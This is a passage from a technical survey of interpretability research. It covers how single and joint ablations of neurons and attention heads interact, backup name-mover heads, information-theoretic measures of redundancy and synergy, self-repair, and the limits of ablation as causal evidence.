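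Yavuz's method could also miss some interactions. It selects neurons that have an effect on their own or have a large gradient, so it would miss a completely dormant backup neuron, which has neither. Interventions at the last token also can't affect a first step that the model completes earlier in the prompt.

### The indirect-object circuit

The prompt about John and Mary is the basis of one of the best-understood circuits in a language model. It consists of attention heads instead of neurons, but the arithmetic of single and joint effects is the same. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), GPT-2 small finds the answer in three steps:

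1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Induction heads do the same job by a different mechanism.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") stop the next group from attending to the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Another group, the negative name movers, makes the right answer less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty when the model is wrong. A further group, the backup name movers, normally contributes little but takes over the copying when an experimenter removes the regular name movers.

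Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt in which no name occurs twice. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75 on average. Removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads on 860 of the pairs.

This is possible because the margin can become negative. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so with all 144 overwritten, the final position should have no information about who gave the drink to whom. The margin should then be close to zero on average, which implies it was about 3.7 in the intact model. Removing only the circuit would leave it at about −1.1, so the model would rank "John" above the correct name. The other 118 heads raise the margin when the circuit is present and lower it when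 the circuit is absent, as the interaction of −2.52 indicated.

In a strict conjunction, removing both groups does as much damage as removing one. Here, removing both does less damage than removing one, because one of the groups becomes harmful once the other is gone. A backup circuit doesn't behave this way either. A negative interaction this large is therefore poor evidence that the model combines the two groups' information.

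Pairs of heads are easier to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the nine heads that supply information about the repeated name with each of the four S-inhibition heads, and found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs, from −0.004 to −0.503. A serial chain should produce this sub-additivity, because the S-inhibition heads depend on what the earlier heads send them. Once one stage is removed, removing the other has less effect.

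Positive interactions don't always mean backup either. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had one. Removing one of the negative name movers raises the margin by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 after a particular S-inhibition head has been removed. Measured as damage, these effects are −1.25 and −0.62, so the interaction is about 0.6. It is positive because the negative name mover depends on the S-inhibition head to lower the margin, not because it replaces that head. Reading a positive interaction as backup assumes that both components support the right answer.

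### Backup heads

The three regular name movers and the eight backups form the clearest known case of backup in a trained language model. Gong and colleagues measured the effects of removing them by zero ablation, starting from a margin of 2.57:

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 regular name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

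The joint effect of all 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their single effects, while the effects of a random set of the same size are approximately additive. Within each group, the effects are close to additive or slightly sub-additive, so the excess comes from the interaction between the regular heads and the backups. This interaction is the joint effect minus the effect of each group, 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is more than half of the joint effect.

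The measure is a margin against a fixed rival, so a threshold between right and wrong answers can't have created the excess. Layer normalization could still create the appearance of compensation, because removing a large contribution can make all the remaining ones count for more. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the normalization scale fixed at its original values. The backups' effects still grew about 81 percent as much as before, so rescaling explains little of the growth.

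They also calculated how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin. The regular name movers contribute 2.52 in the intact model. After they are removed, the backups' contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. The documented backups therefore account for only about half of the direct compensation. Much of the rest could come from heads that no longer lower the margin, such as the negative name movers.

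Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the regular name movers while forcing the backups to keep their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The response also grew gradually, with the average effect of removing a backup rising from 0.05 to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 as they removed one, two and then three regular name movers.

Conditional co-ablation, their search for heads whose effect grows after other heads are removed, ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time. The best attribution method they tried on the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely their activity tracks that of the regular name movers is simpler and did almost as well, at 93 percent. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the regular name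 movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in the output. When they removed these sets instead and ranked the heads again, a backup came out above another head only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

The label "backup" is less reliable for individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who replaced activations with values from another prompt, checked the four backups that behave most like regular name movers. Three had almost the same effect whether or not the regular name movers were present, with interactions of at most 0.02, so they were contributing additively all along. Other heads in the group did respond when the name movers were removed. The effect of one grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming the right answer to supporting it.

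Gong and colleagues found some evidence of similar compensation among induction heads in eight other models. Removing the four main induction heads together with ten heads that their method selected did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four with ten random heads. In three of the models, however, removing the next ten induction heads instead of the method's selection did more damage. The researchers also compared their score with a direct measure of how much each head compensates, across four kinds of circuit. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

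### Six neurons for words after "an"

The next case also involves neurons, and every combination of them. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence its predictions together. They used gradients to find the most influential neurons on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting graph into communities.

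One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

The researchers measured effects by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, keeping only these six, plus four that rank among the most influential on more than 20 percent of all prompts, gave a median of 0.053.

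Removing everything in those layers except the four widely influential neurons gave a median of 3.15, lower than the median from removing only the six. As in the indirect-object circuit, the rest of the network apparently does some harm once the important group is missing.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues switched off the other neurons in the six layers, again sparing the four, and tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts:

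| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| The layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| All except the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Each single effect is at most about 0.01, so the six add up to no more than about 0.06, while the joint effect is 4.50. The neuron in layer 14 is by far the most useful on its own, but the other five can produce the result without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions to the same result.

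Neurons whose effects only add together could also produce these numbers. Suppose the model favors vowel words over consonant words by a margin of 8, and each of six neurons contributes 2. Removing one neuron leaves a margin of 6 and a KL divergence of about 0.0015. Removing all six leaves a margin of −4 and a divergence of about 4.0. That is hundreds of times the sum of the single effects, even though each removal lowers the margin by the same amount. The divergence barely changes while the margin is large, but rises steeply once the margin nears zero.

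The published subsets aren't enough to distinguish this from neurons that compensate for one another. Measuring the margin between "essential" and "crucial" for all 64 subsets would separate the two explanations. Either way, the six neurons are in a sense reused across thousands of different prompts, but they all contribute to one function instead of supplying different parts of an answer, so the community isn't an example of composition.

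Some communities of neurons are not robust to removals. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Two meanings of redundancy

Shilov and colleagues use "redundant" for super-additive effects, as Gong and colleagues do for the name movers and their backups. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* uses it for sub-additive effects. It studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. All 20 pairs of features tested were sub-additive, with a joint effect typically 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects.

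When components are removed, only a positive interaction fits the idea that one is a backup for the other, because a backup matters more once the original is gone. The second component in a sub-additive pair isn't a backup, though removing it after the first may be redundant.

The results from Geneformer fit features that depend on one another better than features that back each other up. Removing a single feature had a large effect, and removing a third after two others usually added little. If the three features were backups for one another, removing the first two would have almost no effect, and removing the third would have the full effect.

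An earlier paper by the same researcher, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), supports this reading. Kendiukhov removed 120 Geneformer features one at a time and recorded 52,116 clear effects on later features. In 80 percent of these cases, the later feature became weaker. Kendiukhov concluded that most features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

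The choice of features makes dependence even more likely. Each triple contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually from the same biological process, and the earlier paper found strong effects between such features. For example, removing a layer-0 feature for DNA damage sharply weakened a layer-5 feature for the same process. These features may be successive stages of one signal, like the heads of the indirect-object circuit. But sharing a process doesn't seem to cause the sub-additivity, because the one triple that mixed two processes had a joint effect of 0.56 of the sum of the individual effects, close to the average of 0.59 for the others.

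The measure may also contribute, because the study adds up the sizes of the single effects, ignoring their signs. If removing one feature raises a later activation by 1 and removing another lowers it by 0.5, additive effects give a joint change of 0.5, which is a third of the summed sizes (1.5).

Each effect is Cohen's *d*, an average change divided by a measure of spread. If that spread is the variation of the change from cell to cell, removing two features increases both the spread and the average. For changes that are equal in size, unrelated across cells and perfectly additive, the ratio would be 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for triples. The reported ratios are 0.74 and 0.59. The match could be a coincidence, but the raw changes need checking before anyone treats the sub-additivity as a property of the model.

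## Evidence from inputs and activity statistics

Researchers can also look for composition without intervening on a network's neurons. They can hide parts of the image, compare a neuron's activity with labels for what the image shows, or calculate how much information several neurons together carry about the class. These studies use words such as "compositional", "redundant" and "synergistic" with different meanings than ablation studies do, and the two kinds of evidence can completely contradict each other.

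### Hiding parts of the image

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for small sets of patches that were enough for a confident classification with all other patches blurred. A set is a minimal sufficient explanation if it gives the class at least 90 percent of the probability that the whole image does, and no smaller set inside it does the same. They then removed patches from each minimal set one at a time and counted its sub-explanations, the subsets that kept at least 50 percent of the original probability.

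Suppose the head, wing and tail of a bird form a minimal set. If the head and wing alone keep 70 percent of the original probability, they are a sub-explanation, but if removing any one patch leaves only 10 percent of it, the set has no sub-explanations.

Jiang and colleagues call a network compositional if it builds its confidence jointly from many patches, so that losing a few only weakens it. They call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets is enough, but each set fails quickly when it loses a patch. The averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs differ greatly between architectures:

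| Network | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 (older convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

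ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. It has many small minimal sets, like a disjunctive network, but also thousands of sub-explanations. The distilled transformer, which was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, has a fifth as many sub-explanations as the ordinary version.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one design element at a time. Making the neurons respond to smaller areas of the image reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40 percent. Both networks normally use layer normalization, which rescales all the channels of an image together. Switching to batch normalization, which rescales each channel separately using its values over many images, reduced the count by a further 78 percent in both networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. Accuracy fell by only half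 a percentage point. The researchers suggest that batch normalization lets a few channels dominate the answer. The strongest channels stood out more in the networks that used it, but they didn't test whether this caused the drop in sub-explanations.

The size of these differences depends on what replaces the hidden patches. Using plain grey instead of blur reduced the count from 7,268 to 1,374 in Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 in ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 in ResNet50. Swin-T's count fell from 24 times ResNet50's to 6 times.

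The averages also don't describe a typical image. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so nine such sets have about 2,300, far fewer than the 7,268 sub-explanations reported for Swin-T. Either a minority of images with much larger sets accounts for most of the average, or the count includes some subsets more than once.

Because the measure is a probability, a network that only adds evidence could look either compositional or like a strict conjunction. Suppose there are two classes, the whole image gives a probability close to 1, and each patch adds a fixed amount to the margin. A minimal set must reach a probability of 0.9, which is a margin of about 2.2, and a sub-explanation must reach a probability of about 0.5, which is a margin of about 0. If each patch adds 0.5 to the margin, a minimal set with a margin of 2.2 can lose any four patches and still count as a sub-explanation,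 so the network looks compositional. If each patch adds 3, losing one patch from a set with the same margin leaves a margin of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31, so the network looks like a strict conjunction.

In the published version, Jiang and colleagues compare compositional behavior to "a linear or sublinear sum". A network that strictly needed every part would have few sub-explanations, so it would count as less compositional. "Compositional" here therefore refers to how gradually confidence falls, not to whether the network reuses its parts for other classes or combines them by a general rule.

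Masking a wheel in the image, unlike ablating wheel neurons, removes the evidence from every neuron that responds to the wheel, including any backups. Masking can therefore show that a network needs wheels and windows together even where backups would prevent ablation from revealing this, but it can't locate the neurons involved.

The image regions that matter also vary between networks. When Jiang and colleagues gradually revealed the regions most important to VGG19, ConvNeXt-T reached an average of 82 percent of its normal confidence, after adjusting for its confidence on a fully blurred image. VGG19 reached only 65 percent when they revealed the regions most important to ConvNeXt-T.

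### Logical descriptions of neurons

Labeling a neuron with a single concept such as "water" can miss a more complicated pattern in its activity. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that describe when a neuron is active. The neurons they studied were the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize places. For the search, they used images in which people had labeled the pixels with 1,105 concepts.

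Each neuron's mask was the 0.5 percent of pixels where the neuron was most active. A concept's score was its intersection over union (IoU) with that mask, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. The search kept the ten best concepts, combined each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this until the combinations reached a maximum length. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16.

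Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one. The scores are also low. If the marked area and the area that fits the formula are the same size, a score of 0.16 means that only 28 percent of each area overlaps the other. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula, and showed that 10 to 40 percent of the earlier method's formulas scored lower than the best one when concepts overlapped.

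Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated ones. Many of the meaningful formulas were lists of alternatives, such as "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". Ten of the 88 meaningful neurons detected one concept except where another was present, such as a neuron for water that isn't blue.

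These formulas are a poor way to find neurons that assemble an object from parts. AND requires two labels on the same pixel, which a wheel and a window seldom share. The formula for a neuron that responds only to windows above wheels might therefore be "car" or "wheel OR window". Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" to future work. A formula also doesn't describe how the network computes the neuron's activity. A neuron that fits "water AND NOT blue" might combine a water detector with a blue detector, or it might just respond to the texture of murky ponds.

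The researchers measured the network's accuracy on the images that activated each neuron. Neurons with better-fitting formulas tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language network that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons with the best-fitting formulas in that network often detected superficial clues, such as the word "nobody". Neither correlation measures a neuron's effect on the network's answer. For example, a neuron that detects clearly visible toilets and sinks might be active mainly on easy pictures of bathrooms and contribute nothing to the answer.

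Mu and Andreas came closer to testing causation by using the formulas to design misleading inputs. The neuron for water that isn't blue has a large weight on the class "swimming hole", so they made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole. The answer changed to "grotto", and several networks that they had not used to find the formula made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", as predicted from a neuron that responded to both ice and clean rooms, but this worked only in the original network. In the language network, changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly classify the sentence as contradicting a description of women preparing a meal.

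These changes show that the formulas can predict mistakes. But turning water blue alters the activity of many neurons, so the neuron that the formula describes may not be responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as causal proof. An experimenter could test the neuron by restoring its original activation while the network processes the altered picture. If the answer returned to "swimming hole", much of the effect would depend on that neuron.

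### Redundant and synergistic information

Information measures describe how the activity of several neurons relates to the class. Information about the class is redundant if either of two neurons provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed a way to divide the total information into such components. For two neurons, the total is the sum of the redundant information, the synergistic information, and the information unique to each neuron.

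*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example of pure synergy. One source is a random bit, and the other is the exclusive-or of that bit and the target, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither source alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it, so they carry one bit of synergistic information.

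Most cases are less clear, because researchers can measure only three quantities (the information in each neuron and in both together) but have to determine four components from them. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that this requires an additional definition and that no single definition is best for every purpose. A common choice sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two neurons' individual amounts of information.

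This choice can produce synergy even when the parts are independent. In the earlier example with five animals and five objects, suppose all 25 combinations are equally common. The animal neurons as a group carry 2.32 bits about the class, as do the object neurons, and together the two groups carry 4.64 bits. The groups share no information, so all of it should be unique. But the common definition gives 2.32 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 2.32 bits of synergy.

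The O-information avoids dividing the total into components and measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduced it. For a collection *Z* of *n* variables, such as some neurons and the class label, it is

Ω = (*n* − 2) *H*(*Z*) + Σ [*H*(*Z_j*) − *H*(*Z* without *Z_j*)],

where the sum runs over all the variables and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable or set of variables in bits. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does.

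If two independent neurons are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and the class is their exclusive-or, any two of the three variables determine the third. The joint entropy is then 2 bits for all three variables and for any pair, and each variable alone has 1 bit, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. If both neurons are instead copies of the class, every entropy is 1 bit and Ω is 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) gives the same signs for these two systems. For the animals and objects, Ω is 0.

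A positive value can also have nothing to do with the class. Three identical neurons and an unrelated label together have an O-information of +1, because the neurons are redundant with one another.

### When information and ablation disagree

The exclusive-or and the two copies also show how differently the same neurons can rate on information and on ablation. A readout, the part of the network that turns the two neurons' activations *a* and *b* into an answer, can compute the exclusive-or as ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 × ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). As in the example from Amjad and colleagues, neither neuron carries any information about the class by itself, but setting either one to zero reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 percent, as much as setting both to zero.

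The interaction is −50 points, as in the parity task. Removing neurons that carry fully synergistic information therefore has a sub-additive effect, although "synergy" might suggest a super-additive one. The whole interaction comes from inputs that turn both neurons on, where the correct output is 0. Removing one neuron changes the output to 1, but removing both returns it to 0.

Now suppose that *a* and *b* are always identical and the class equals their shared value. Each neuron carries the full bit, so their information is entirely redundant. If the readout uses only *a*, removing *a* lowers accuracy by 50 points, removing *b* does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 50. The interaction is zero, so there is no sign of backup. Other readouts of the same two neurons give different results:

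| Neurons | Readout | Information about the class | Accuracy lost without *a*, *b*, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Exclusive-or | 1 bit, synergistic | 50, 50, 50 | −50 |
| Identical | Uses only *a* | 1 bit, redundant | 50, 0, 50 | 0 |
| Identical | Either is enough | 1 bit, redundant | 0, 0, 50 | +50 |
| Identical | Needs both | 1 bit, redundant | 50, 50, 50 | −50 |

When intact, the three networks with identical neurons have exactly the same activity and give the same answers, so ablation can distinguish them but no statistic of that activity can. However, the exclusive-or and the readout that needs both copies have the same average ablation effects, although their information is of opposite kinds.

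Riedl and Rosas associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility. The exclusive-or is fragile in this way, since losing either neuron destroys the answer. The identical neurons are robust only when either one is enough to produce the answer.

### Measurements in trained networks

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied the O-information to 20 small networks trained on MNIST digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They searched each layer for the sets of neurons with the highest and lowest O-information when combined with the class label, using sets of increasing size. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. The researchers suggest that the first layer detects general features that many digits share, such as edges, while the last layer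 specializes in the classification.

The first-layer result may partly reflect neurons that respond to the same strokes, since the O-information also counts redundancy unrelated to the class. Synergy in the last layer doesn't show that the output combines those neurons non-additively, because the measure uses only their activity and the correct labels, not the outgoing weights.

Clauw and colleagues avoided ordinary ablation because it produces activations unlike those the network had in training. Instead, they reset the weights of the most synergistic neurons and retrained them while freezing the rest. Accuracy fell less than when they did the same with random neurons or with neurons chosen for their individual information. This suggests that the synergistic sets are useful for building a smaller network. But like other retraining experiments, this one doesn't measure how much the original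 network depended on them.

Information measures and ablation seem to agree better in language models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly each attention head responded as a model generated text, then ranked the heads by how synergistic or redundant their activity was with that of other heads. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, a pattern that appeared only with training. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also harmed performance on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

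Fragile synergy could explain this result, but so could the position of the heads. The synergistic heads came mostly from the middle layers, while the random ones came from the whole model, so the middle layers may matter more for these tasks. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. The study also didn't compare joint effects with sums of single effects, so it doesn't show that the synergistic heads interact when removed.

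*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a channel reveals about the task from whether other channels in its layer could replace it. The study used three convolutional architectures trained on small photographs in 100 classes. In the early layers, 28 to 48 percent of channels had a single near-duplicate. In the deepest layers, 67 to 78 percent needed at least ten other channels to reproduce their activity about as well as the whole layer could.

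In their results, the ratio of redundant to synergistic information about the margin was about 0.24 in early layers, 0.18 in middle layers and 0.25 to 0.37 in deep ones, so there was no simple change from redundancy to synergy with depth. By this measure, synergy was relatively strongest in the middle layers, as in the language models, whereas in the small digit networks it was strongest at the end. However, the three studies used different measures, so the disagreement may not reflect a difference between the networks.

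Safaai and colleagues also intervened on channels to test whether they were replaceable. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time, then repeated each removal, replacing the channel's activity with an estimate computed as a weighted sum of eight other channels in the same layer. Among channels whose removal clearly increased the network's error, the estimate reduced the error in 84.3 percent of cases and reversed a median of 68.7 percent of the increase. Recovery was greater when the eight channels predicted the removed channel well. Among channels with similar amounts of information about the task, that amount did not predict recovery.

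The eight intact channels therefore held much of the information the network had lost. The later layers had access to it but did not use it to compensate, much like the readout that uses only one of two identical neurons. Removing the original channel did damage while all eight were still working, and most of that damage disappeared only when the experimenters calculated the replacement and inserted it themselves.

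## What ablation leaves undetermined about causal structure

When an experimenter removes a group of neurons and the network's answer changes, the removal caused the change, because nothing else differed between the two runs. But an ablation shows what the network does after an intervention, and researchers usually want to know how the intact network reaches its answer. Inferring the second from the first requires further assumptions, each of which can be false.

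### Replacement values

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces, and later neurons may then respond in ways they otherwise never do. This is the usual criticism of zero ablation, but replacing activations with their averages can cause the same problem. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages moves the pair to the center of the circle, a state it never otherwise occupies, even though each average is an ordinary value for that neuron alone.

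Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that resampling can also create unnatural combinations of values. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other can give (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. Such swaps always produce natural states only if every combination of the neurons' values occurs naturally.

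Ablation can put the network in an unusual state, which could affect comparisons of single and joint effects. Wheels and windows usually appear together, so removing only the wheel neurons may create a more unusual state than removing both groups, which leaves the network in a state like the one produced by a picture without a car. Part of an interaction could then arise because the single removals create unusual states.

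How much the replacement value matters varies between models. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed a random half of the neurons inside the attention heads of four transformers and measured accuracy:

| Model | Intact | Most common value | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (text) | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
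| OPT 1.3B (text) | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT (images) | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, probably because most of these neurons have activations centered on zero. The activations of ReLU neurons aren't centered on zero, so the two methods may give different results for them. Resampling looks worst, but the replacement activations came from random text or random pixels, so this result doesn't count against resampling from real images that differ in one known part.

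An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range is often harmless. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU neurons is positive. They add the average difference between the classes to two class-B states, and both outputs change to A. One output changes through a neuron that class A normally uses, while the other changes entirely through a neuron that is silent on every natural input. Judged only by the outputs, both interventions would count as successes.

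To find out how common such false successes are, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million interventions. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. The distance from an altered state to the nearest natural state didn't identify those interventions, and on one task it did worse than guessing in every model. A better test restricted later neurons to their range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

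The best evidence against the worry about hidden pathways comes from the same study, where at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. However, the test was unreliable for pathways in which each neuron stays in its normal range but the combination is unnatural, as in the disc example.

### Self-repair

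A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because later parts of the network may compensate for its loss within the same run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, the researchers measured two effects on the logit of the model's answer. The direct effect is what the layer contributes with all later layers held at their original outputs. The total effect is the drop in the logit when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

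In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, though it should be at least as large if later layers also depend on the missing output. For example, after the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the favored answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

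Self-repair produces a super-additive effect. Suppose layer A adds 1.0 to the logit and a later layer B adds 0.2, but B adds 0.9 when A is removed. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.3, removing B lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 1.2. The interaction is +0.7, the amount by which B compensates.

Earlier researchers suspected that dropout causes networks to develop backups, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied compensated for ablations even though it was trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. They also note that compensation was usually incomplete, so single ablations still provide some information. Holding later layers at their original outputs removes the compensation, but the ablation then measures only the component's direct effect.

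Before this study, researchers had found the backup heads in GPT-2, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues later showed how much the ranking of such heads depends on the method. They ranked the 144 heads by removal and by insertion, which means copying a head's normal output into a run on a prompt without a repeated name. The head with the largest insertion effect (2.58) ranked only twelfth by removal (0.29). The four backup heads that behave most like the regular name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by insertion but between 15th and 128th by removal. Insertion can also understate a head's role. Heads that detect the repeated name ranked high by removal and mostly low by insertion, because their signal is useless unless other heads are working normally.

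### Two rocks and one bottle

Removing one cause at a time can miss causes, as a standard example from philosophy shows. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. The rocks arrive together, and either would have been enough to break it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller calls this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Only Suzy's rock was the actual cause, but the bottle would still have broken without it.

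Overdetermination and preemption can both arise in the backup circuit from the theory section, whose output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the activations of neurons A and B. Under overdetermination, both activations are 1. Under preemption, A is at 1 and keeps B at 0, but B rises to 1 if A is ablated.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its original value |
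|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary single and joint removals give the same results in both networks, although B contributes to the intact output in only one of them. A super-additive effect therefore doesn't show which neurons contributed to the intact output. Removing the other neuron while holding B at its original value does, which is why it was informative to freeze GPT-2's backup heads while removing the regular name movers.

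Mueller recommends inserting activations as well as removing them, and considers two objections. The first is that networks are continuous, so most causes should have at least a small measurable effect. Mueller partly agrees, and noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no list. The second is that missing a few causes is acceptable. Mueller replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing causes would not be a random sample.

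Causal dependence can also fail to pass along a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, wheel neurons might strongly drive a car neuron, and the car neuron might strongly affect the answer, while removing the wheel neurons leaves the answer unchanged.

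This is another reason to measure the neuron that combines the parts as well as the final answer. Mueller did this with a feature that helps a small language model continue numbered lists. A map based on effects on the output showed no inputs to the feature. When Mueller measured effects on the feature's own activation instead, the map showed a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number lists and then to detectors of increasing sequences.

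### Several circuits for one behavior

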